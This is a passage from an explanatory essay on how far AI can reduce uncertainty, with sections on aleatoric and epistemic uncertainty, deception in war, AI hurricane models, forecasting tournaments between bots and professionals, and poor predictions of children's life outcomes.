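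The researchers used this finding to build a system that monitors the probe's output during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when the output suggests that a problem is unanswerable. Abstention on one set of unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest of the five models and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

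These probes were trained on mathematics problems, so they may not work on other kinds of missing information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examined whether the same internal signal appears when a problem omits a quantity, when a passage lacks the answer, and when nobody knows the answer. In conversations with incomplete requests, using a probe to decide when the model should ask for clarification worked nearly as well as telling the system which requests were incomplete. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually give to outsiders, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't run one, though they can ask it how confident it is, as a percentage, or repeat their question.

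## Which kinds of uncertainty can be removed, and by what

A calibrated confidence of 70% means that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have prevented those errors. People disagree about how much uncertainty AI can remove. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Russian statement about AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Hughes expects AI to make battlefields more confusing (*Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, 2020). To judge between these views, we need to know where the uncertainty comes from.

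### Chance and ignorance

Researchers often measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If an outcome $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p_y$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y.$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Now let $J$ be some unknown fact about the process that produces $Y$. The entropy then splits into two parts:

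$$H(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid J)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J;Y)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty that would remain if we learned $J$. The epistemic part, called mutual information, is the average amount of uncertainty that learning $J$ would remove. We calculate both from what we know so far, so they can change as data arrive.

Suppose our lender doesn't know whether a recession has begun. If it has, 20% of borrowers will default, and otherwise 5% will. He considers the two equally likely, so a given borrower has a 12.5% chance of defaulting, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.54 bits. If he knew the state of the economy, the entropy would be 0.72 bits in a recession and 0.29 bits otherwise, or about 0.50 on average. So 0.50 bits are aleatoric and only 0.04 are epistemic.

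The epistemic part of the uncertainty matters much more for the lender's whole business than for any one loan. Among 1,000 borrowers, chance typically moves the number of defaults up or down by about ten, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. But the recession affects all the borrowers at once, and determines whether he should expect 50 defaults or 200.

### Why the line moves

Whether uncertainty can be removed depends on what we count as knowable. A die roll has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, and most people would attribute all of it to chance. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, so it is random only in a model that omits that detail. A camera that let an observer rule out three of the six faces while the die was still moving would remove one bit of uncertainty. In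 standard quantum mechanics, however, no further detail exists that would fix when a radioactive atom decays, so no measurement can remove that uncertainty.

The same applies to the lender's files. If 5% of borrowers default and he keeps no payment records, he has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each borrower and may well call it chance. With the payment records from the earlier example, the average falls to 0.27 bits. The difference is small, but that part of the uncertainty existed only because he lacked the records.

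Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that "irreducible" always means irreducible given a particular set of information. They attribute prediction error to badly measured or missing features, badly measured outcomes, a model that doesn't match the true relationship, and chance. The remaining error would measure chance only if the features, outcomes and model were all perfect. Nobody can confirm that they are, because a relevant feature may exist that no one has thought to measure. If two borrowers have identical files but different outcomes, the files don't contain enough information to predict those outcomes, but additional information might make them predictable.

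An outcome may therefore be predictable even if predictions of it have been poor, but steady progress doesn't prove that progress will continue. Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random and some data impossible to collect. They also note that the amount of chance depends on the question. For example, it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now.

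Researchers disagree on how to classify uncertainty even in a simple example. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe one school that calls the resulting error aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model is a line. Another school calls it epistemic, because fitting a curve would remove it. A developer who follows the first school may stop looking for a better model.

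In a conversation, uncertainty can change from irreducible to reducible from one message to the next. The uncertainty about the dog's dose is irreducible if the chatbot has only the owner's question, and reducible if it can ask for the weight. If the owner doesn't know the weight either, the uncertainty remains irreducible until someone weighs the dog. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the two labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. This is a little too strong, since radioactive decay doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but it describes most practical cases well. Kirchhof and colleagues still find the terms useful as long as people define them, for instance when developers choose which new training cases to collect.

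### A remedy for each source

In practice, asking what would reduce an uncertainty is more useful than deciding what to call it. The table combines the sources of epistemic uncertainty that Haußmann and colleagues distinguish with the measurement problems that Yan and Rahal describe.

| Source of uncertainty | Example in lending | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | Two training runs on the same data give different models | Better training methods, or averaging several models |
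| Too few cases | Only 50 past defaulters | More cases of the same kind |
| Unsuitable model | A straight line where the risk follows a curve | A more flexible model or better assumptions |
| Poor or missing measurements | No payment records | Better records or new features |
| New conditions | A recession | Data from the new conditions, or expert knowledge of them |

Better algorithms can fix unstable training and unsuitable models. Small samples, poor measurements and new conditions usually require new information about the world. No program can get below the Bayes risk with the same inputs. But an AI system can help collect new inputs, as MAI-DxO did by asking questions and ordering tests.

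### More data of the wrong kind

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructed an example in which this definition contradicts the entropy formula.

A fair coin toss that nobody sees sets a number $J$ to 0 or 1. In the region $X=0$, each outcome $Y$ is a fresh coin toss independent of $J$, while in the region $X=1$, every outcome equals $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the task is to predict $Y$ at $X=1$. A rough parallel is a drug that doctors have tested only in adults, but whose effect in children depends on something that makes no difference in adults.

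1. Without any data, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(Y)$ is one bit.
2. Anyone who knew $J$ would know $Y$, so $H(Y \mid J)$ is zero. None of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the epistemic part $I(J;Y)$ is the whole bit.
3. Any particular series of $n$ outcomes at $X=0$ has a probability of $(1/2)^n$, whether $J$ is 0 or 1. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(J=1 \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot (\tfrac12)^n}{\tfrac12 \cdot (\tfrac12)^n + \tfrac12 \cdot (\tfrac12)^n} = \tfrac12.$$

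4. A million training cases therefore leave the full bit of uncertainty. A single observation at $X=1$ reveals $J$ and removes all of it.

The formula makes this bit epistemic, but more training data can't remove it, so by the common definition it isn't. It can't be aleatoric either, because one observation from elsewhere is enough to remove it. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty:

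- **Aleatoric** uncertainty remains even when $J$ is known.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic** uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic** uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

Most researchers would probably reply that by "more data" they mean some kind of data from some source, which removes the contradiction. Young accepts this but answers that many systems are built on the narrower meaning. When such a system finds a case with high epistemic uncertainty, it requests more data from the usual source, which wastes money in this example.

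The example also works with noise. Suppose outcomes at $X=1$ equal $J$ only 90% of the time. Then 0.47 bits of the uncertainty about an outcome there are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic, and unlimited data from $X=0$ change neither. One observation at $X=1$ reduces the epistemic part to 0.21 bits on average, two reduce it to 0.12, and ten reduce it to less than 0.01.

Real training data are rarely completely uninformative. If even a tiny share of them comes from $X=1$, the epistemic uncertainty will eventually shrink towards zero, but this may take a very long time. If one case in 10,000 comes from $X=1$, a dataset of 7,800 cases still leaves at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty on average. For a developer with a limited budget, that is not much better than having completely uninformative data.

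New data can increase the epistemic part. Suppose $J$ and $Y$ are independent tosses of fair coins, so learning $J$ gives no information about $Y$. A sensor then reports whether the two coins match. We still don't know how $Y$ landed, but learning $J$ would now tell us. The total uncertainty about $Y$ is still one bit, but all of it has moved from aleatoric to epistemic. A rise in measured epistemic uncertainty therefore isn't always bad, because it can mean that we have learned which observation would resolve the uncertainty.

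### When models agree

Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained the same way from different random starting values. If the models disagree about a case, the developers infer that the data don't determine the answer. Young shows that the models can agree even when the data don't determine it.

In this part of the paper, the models learn from many simulated problems, as tabular foundation models do. $J$ is 0 in half of the problems and 1 in the other half, so the best prediction at $X=1$ is 50%, and every well-trained model learns to give it. Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on the noisy version, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits (0.368 in the natural-logarithm units that the paper uses). The disagreement between the networks was about 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits by the end.

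The models' prediction of 50% and the total uncertainty it implies are correct, but the split between removable and irremovable uncertainty is wrong. Someone who sees eight models agree on 50% will conclude that the outcome is a coin toss and stop collecting data, even though one observation at $X=1$ would help a great deal. Held-out test cases from $X=0$ wouldn't expose the mistake, because 50% is the right forecast there.

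Disagreement can also mislead in the other direction. Models that fit the same dataset exactly may differ at new points only because they started from different values. For linear models, Young proved that doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data are the same. In practice, ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, so their disagreement may still be a useful warning, but its size is hard to interpret.

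Evidence from ordinary models supports the same conclusion. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, which compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so a system that reports both may be giving nearly the same information twice.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a die, an opponent may change his behavior because someone has learned to predict it. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's moves to playing rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an opponent has played rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. A program that learns this pattern will always play paper, winning half of the rounds and losing a quarter. If the opponent notices, he can switch to scissors and win every round. Until the program adjusts, relying on its records of earlier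 games is worse than choosing at random. The opponent can also choose at random with equal probabilities, which makes records of past games useless.

About two hundred years ago, Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that three quarters of what a commander must base his actions on is hidden in clouds of uncertainty. The phrase "fog of war" goes back to this imagery. Some of the uncertainty comes from bad information and some from chance. News arrives in pieces, and each new piece can upset the plans based on the last, so a commander can know more than before and yet be less certain.

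The enemy's reactions create a deeper difficulty. Clausewitz argued that a theory can only deal with classes of events, while the enemy's response to a particular move is an individual case. He thought it impossible to build a theory of war that would support a commander on all sides like a scaffolding. But he considered the enemy partly predictable. He wrote that each side uses the laws of probability to infer the other's plans from its character, actions and situation.

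Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security*, that machine learning should raise the value of good data and clear judgement because it makes prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. By judgement they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. For a lender, the chance of default is a prediction, but how bad it would be to refuse a reliable borrower is a judgement, which cannot be derived from a forecast of defaults, however accurate.

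Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), predicts that AI will work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in military logistics. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and goals disputed. Clear goals combined with poor data are dangerous, because a machine may act on a bad prediction and fire at the wrong target. The essay also argues that opponents will adapt to good predictions, perhaps by inventing new tactics, feeding the system false data, or presenting targets that are controversial to attack. Wars could then become longer and less decisive, even as particular tasks become more predictable.

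The essay's argument rests on economics and military history, not on measurements of how AI affects uncertainty in actual wars. It also treats AI mainly as a tool for prediction. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that proposes whole courses of action, so the division of work between machines and officers has already changed. The point about opponents doesn't depend on that division, because an enemy has reason to mislead any predictor that works, human or machine.

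Small physical changes can deceive a machine. Hughes describes how a few strips of tape made a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph sign, and some paint made a program classify a toy-sized turtle as a rifle. People can also corrupt their own side's data. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress by counting enemy dead, and Gallitelli recounts that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later studied American commanders and found that only 2% considered the body count an effective measure of success. Independent counts might have corrected those figures, but more computing power would not have.

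### What better sensing can do

The case for AI is strongest where physical facts limit what an opponent can do. An army can't hide a thousand trucks as easily as a player of rock-paper-scissors can change his mind. Probasco and colleagues accept that decision support systems can add clarity. They mention tools that work out from an image which places a sniper could see, and predictions of where a ballistic missile will land. Goldfarb and Lindsay agree that information technology has significantly improved awareness of the battlefield. Clausewitz thought that theory was easier for tactics than for strategy, because physical things matter more in tactics, and that junior officers faced far less uncertainty than a commander-in-chief.

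Statistics from past battles can also help. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's study of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991, which found that force ratios and similar measures are useful for estimating results, along with factors that are harder to count, such as morale and surprise. But Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics.

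Deception can counteract the reduction in uncertainty that sensing provides. Suppose an enemy column is equally likely to take the north road or the south road, and drone images indicate the correct road 90% of the time. The images reduce the uncertainty from one bit to 0.47 bits. Now suppose the enemy uses decoys that sometimes reverse which road the images indicate.

| Share of cases with decoys | Images point to the correct road | Remaining uncertainty |
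|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 10% | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| 40% | 58% | 0.98 bits |

If the enemy uses decoys in 40% of cases, the images are hardly better than a guess, but an analyst who hasn't heard about the decoys will still be 90% confident. Decoys use up trucks, fuel and time, though. If the enemy can use them in only one case in ten, the images are still quite useful, and the enemy has fewer trucks for the real attack. The analyst can also look for evidence that is harder to fake. One intercepted order may reveal a new plan, while records of earlier campaigns may contain no information about it, like the data from $X=0$ in Young's example.

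Hughes objects that new technology brings new confusion. US defence leaders made similar promises for networked sensors in the 1990s, and one commentator later remarked that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. Faster weapons leave less time to think. In a RAND war game he describes, one side withdrew troops to calm the situation, and machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. Commanders then had to guess how the machines on both sides would interpret each move, as well as what the enemy intended. These are good reasons to expect new kinds of uncertainty, but they don't establish that total uncertainty will rise. A commander who knows where the enemy's trucks are may be better off even if he has less time to decide.

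### How far the claim holds

AI can't remove every kind of uncertainty, and greater intelligence alone won't change that. A perfect reasoner that has seen a million cases where $X=0$ still has to guess what happens when $X=1$. A perfect predictor of rock-paper-scissors players does no better than chance against a player who chooses moves by rolling a die. The Russian hope of eliminating uncertainty in war is therefore unrealistic.

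AI can remove much of the uncertainty in some cases. How much depends on which observations are available and whether anyone has an interest in falsifying them, and it differs greatly between tomorrow's weather and the course of a person's life. Before treating a 50% forecast as a coin toss, it helps to ask whether some obtainable fact would change it. The dog's owner can get such a fact by reading a number on a scale, but no such fact exists for the decay of a radioactive atom.

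People can also act sensibly under uncertainty they can't remove. A player who chooses between rock, paper and scissors at random will, on average, win as often as he loses, whatever his opponent does. The lender without payment records made a profit although he had no idea which borrowers would default.

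## How much uncertainty better data and models have removed so far

We can check how much uncertainty better data and models have removed in fields where people have compared predictions with outcomes for years. A good measure is skill, an idea from weather forecasting, which is how much better a model predicts than a simple reference method. In a town where it rains one day in fifty, someone who always forecasts dry weather is right 98% of the time, so a model has to do better than that to show skill. Meteorologists usually compare their models with persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (tomorrow will be like the average for the date).

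Machine learning has recently made hurricane forecasts much more accurate. It now predicts world events about as well as professional forecasters, but its predictions of how individual lives will turn out are hardly better than those of a rule based on a single fact.

### Hurricanes

Traditional hurricane models start from measurements of the atmosphere and solve the equations of physics to predict what happens next. Google DeepMind's model also starts from the current state of the atmosphere, but it learned how weather develops from nearly 20 terabytes of past atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which summarises results published in *Nature* in August 2026, reports that for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At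 the pace of the previous 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

Developers who test a model on past storms may tune it, even unintentionally, to outcomes they already know. Live forecasts rule this out. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, covering 13 storms in the 2025 Atlantic season. The DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. A circle with a radius of 165 nautical miles has about a fifth of the area of one with a radius of 360. The US model performed poorly that year, but DeepMind's also beat the official forecasts of the National Hurricane Center, whose specialists combine several models.

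DeepMind's hurricane model did well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) ranks it as the season's most accurate model so far, with better track forecasts than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In meteorologist Michael Lowry's figures up to September 6, its lead over the official track forecasts was as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about equal on storm strength. In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the right area from the start. This is weak evidence because it is only one storm, but it is consistent with the model's record over two seasons.

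The model had no better measurements of the atmosphere than its competitors, so part of their error came from the models themselves and not from chance or missing measurements, and a better model could remove it. Nobody yet knows exactly how the model predicts a storm's strength accurately from data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, which experts had considered too coarse for this purpose. Google DeepMind calls this an open research question.

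Considerable uncertainty remains, and the model represents it by producing many possible scenarios for each storm. It produced 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number helps with rare dangers, such as a storm that suddenly intensifies. If such an event has a 1% chance, there is a 61% probability that none of 50 scenarios will include it ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$), whereas about ten of 1,000 will. These counts are useful only if the scenarios are calibrated.

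Hurricane forecasters still choose between models. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. His specialists use their experience to choose the models that suit a particular storm, and combine their forecasts. According to Brown, the training of the AI models also builds on physics-based models, so AI has not made those models unnecessary.

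### Why weather forecasts run out

No measurement of the atmosphere is perfect, and small errors grow. Suppose that a forecast's error doubles every two days, so that an initial error of $e_0$ becomes

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/2}$$

after $t$ days. If better satellites halve the initial error, forecasts stay useful for two days longer. Another halving gains another two days, so forecasters could look as far ahead as they liked if they could afford good enough measurements.

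In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere may be less forgiving, because errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each halving then gains less time than the one before. If the first gains two days, the second one day and the third half a day, the total gain is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ days},$$

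however good the measurements become. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for predicting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks. A three-day hurricane forecast is well inside it, which left room for improvement.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They adjusted the recorded starting conditions until the model's forecasts matched the later weather as closely as possible, and those forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Forecasters could not do this in advance, because the adjustments require knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also seem to compensate for flaws in GraphCast, since they helped a second model much less.

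Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that very small errors did not grow as quickly in an AI weather model as they should according to physics. Such a model would make the weather look predictable indefinitely. The two-week limit may be too pessimistic, but we can't determine that from a model that misses the fastest-growing errors.

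### World events

Elections, company results and wars don't follow known equations, and many questions about them come up only once. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has held six tournaments since 2024 that compare AI programs, or bots, with professional forecasters. According to its analysis of the spring 2026 round, the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The organisers formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

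The scores compare the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}.$$

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
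|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the fourth round, held in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus counted 54 bot-makers and 348 questions, and the bots were still far behind. Within a year, the gap had almost disappeared. The latest difference has a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), so a gap at least this large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be somewhat better.

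Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the selection of bots also mattered a great deal.

### What a tie between forecasters shows

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting scores can only rank forecasters against each other, because a high success rate may just mean that the questions were easy. Two forecasters will tie if both always say 50% for coin tosses, where almost all the uncertainty remains, or if both always say 100% for sunrises, where there was none to begin with.

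Comparing both teams with a simple reference forecast would give more information. Suppose half of the events in a tournament happen, so that always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. If both teams score 0.10, they have removed 60% of the squared error, but if both score 0.24, they have removed only 4%. The Metaculus result would be a tie in both cases. The large gap in 2025 shows that the questions in that round were not pure chance, since nobody can consistently beat a competitor at forecasting fair coins.

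Even with the Brier scores, we could not tell how much of the remaining uncertainty better data or models could remove. Bots and professionals read much the same news, so they may have extracted nearly everything it contains, or they may have missed the same clues. Both may also lack a fact that a company's finance department already knows.

Forecasting can also improve beyond human accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues about superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting contests. They could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so the ordinary forecasters' errors at 300 days were partly avoidable. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second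 place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and a third AI came fifth.

Whether AI has matched the superforecasters is disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate their performance on newer questions. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, and it concedes that its sample is small. It fairly points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, and a tie over three months tells us little about forecasts for the next five years.

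### Individual lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers competed to predict how children's lives would turn out. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, mostly to unmarried parents. Interviewers had surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The competitors received 12,942 features from these surveys for each of 4,242 families, along with the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

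Their accuracy measure was $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting $\bar y$ for every family scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The best scores among the 160 submissions were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than with the average alone ($\sqrt{1-0.19} = 0.90$). The best models did only slightly better than a regression with four features chosen by an expert.

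Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including health, friendships, drug use and family income, in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They started from more than 15,000 features and tried as many as 15,160 models per outcome, combining two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting up to 50 features and 17 types of model, most with many settings.

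With so many models, some will look good by luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right or come close, but that person's next guess is still no better than anyone else's. Cantrell and colleagues prevented such luck from inflating their results by *nested cross-validation*:

1. Divide the families into five groups and set one group aside.
2. Divide the remaining families into five smaller groups. Train every model on four of these and test it on the fifth, so that each smaller group serves as the test once.
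3. Choose the combination of methods that did best in these tests, retrain it on all the families that were not set aside, and use it to predict the outcomes of the group from step 1.
4. Repeat the process until each of the original five groups has been set aside once, and calculate $R^2$ from all the predictions together.

The families in the final test therefore played no part in training or choosing a model. The median $R^2$ across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The models were best at predicting whether the child's biological parents were married to each other ($R^2$ of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and body mass index (0.59), and household income (0.53). The table gives the median $R^2$ for several overlapping groups of outcomes.

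| Outcomes | Median $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 0.49 |
| Only about a parent | 0.11 |
| Only about the child | 0.02 |
| Scales that combine several answers | 0.06 |
| All outcomes that are not scales | 0.02 |

Scales are easier to predict because accidents in individual answers partly cancel out, as luck does when a lender counts defaults among 1,000 borrowers.

The researchers measured skill by comparing the chosen models with a regression that uses only the feature most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in $R^2$ was 0.01. Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median $R^2$ was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The simple regression did better for 31% of outcomes.

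Height appeared to be an exception. The simple regression used only the child's sex and scored 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the complex models. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62. The complex models' advantage had come mostly from using height at age 9 to predict height at age 15.

A prediction with a low $R^2$ can still be useful. In the earlier lending example, using the payment record reduced the Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0455, an $R^2$ of 0.04, but raised the lender's profit from €45,000 to €55,500. However, the payment record is a single feature, and the lender could use it without machine learning. For most of the 484 outcomes, thousands of models improved little on such a simple rule.

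### Why the predictions missed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the best model in the Challenge. They also divided the average squared error into two parts. If $f^*$ is the Bayes predictor and $\hat f$ the model that the researchers actually trained, then

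$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^*(X))^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-f^*(X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The first part is irreducible only for someone who has these particular features. The interviews suggested three sources of it:

- **Later events.** A boy whom the paper calls Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. That term he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this.
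- **Features that nobody measured.** Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, and the model predicted 3.04. Lola got 3.75. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better one.
- **Features measured too roughly.** Hennessey reported at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual one was 1.25.

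Almost any life is easy to explain convincingly once we know how it turned out, so these cases illustrate possible causes without proving them. The researchers sensibly kept the main interviewer from knowing the child's predicted and actual grades. They also looked for a few additional questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall but found none, since most children's grades depended on things other than the kind of helpful neighbour who mattered to Lola.

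Learning error was probably large as well. Even if an expert narrowed the 12,942 features down to 1,000 and limited the model to using them singly or in pairs, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Adding more children would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Adding more features would reduce the irreducible error, but could increase the learning error because the model would have even more numbers to estimate.

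### Does this prove that lives are unpredictable?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that low scores alone do not show that an outcome is unpredictable. Low scores can also come from models that fall short of the Bayes predictor, from unmeasured features or from a poorly defined outcome. The 160 submissions to the Challenge were varied, but they may still have fallen short of the Bayes predictor because a few thousand families are too few for 12,942 features. Lundberg's interviews also give direct reasons to suspect that important features were not measured.

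Predictability also depends on who is studied. Adolescence is an unstable time, and the study deliberately included many poor families, whose lives tend to be less secure. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention a study of Americans in their forties in which the $R^2$ for the logarithm of hourly wages was 0.53, but total income and employment were hard to predict.

Cantrell and colleagues trained many more models and got similar results, confirming that low predictability extends far beyond the original six outcomes. But this is weak evidence of a limit, because they used data from the same families and deliberately chose methods like those in the Challenge. They name tabular foundation models such as TabPFN as a promising alternative that they have not tried.

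Larger datasets may also help less than their size suggests. In a comparison that Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because every child belonged to the same generation and the researchers measured all the outcomes at about the same time. An agency predicting the future of today's nine-year-olds has to rely on data about children who grew up earlier, under conditions that may have changed. But agencies often need predictions for weeks or months ahead instead of six years, which should be easier.

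The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, with the data and methods now in common use, most predictions about a young person's life several years ahead will be poor. Officials who want to use such predictions should first compare them with a one-feature rule. The evidence doesn't establish how accurate predictions could be with better information. The errors of older hurricane models also looked unavoidable until another model removed some of them, which is a reason not to treat today's best score as a limit.

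### Why the three fields differ

The comparison is not quite fair to researchers who study lives, because they predict six years ahead, while a hurricane forecast covers a few days and a typical Metaculus question a few months. A weather forecast for a particular day six years from now would do no better than the average for that date. A fifteen-year-old's height next month, however, would be easy to predict. How far ahead people can predict depends on how quickly things change, and a great deal changes in a child's life between 9 and 15.

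Weather data are also far better for training models than the Fragile Families data. The same physical laws govern every storm, so a model can apply what it learned from one to the next. Instruments measure the atmosphere around the world every day, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The Fragile Families researchers had five surveys of each child, and what raises one child's grades may not affect another's.

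World events are often unique, so a model can't simply count how similar cases ended. Forecasting bots instead use language models that have learned from a vast range of texts and can read the latest news. That explains how they could catch up with human forecasters so quickly without anyone building a large dataset of past elections or company results. Getting much further ahead may be harder, because the people whose decisions the bots are trying to predict may not have made up their minds yet.

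## Explaining a decision that depends on hundreds of features

A track record shows how often a model is right, but an applicant who is refused a loan will want to know why. Suppose a lender's model uses 300 features and rates her as having a high risk of default. The lender can look up all 300 of her values and every number in the model and still be unable to explain the rating in a few sentences.

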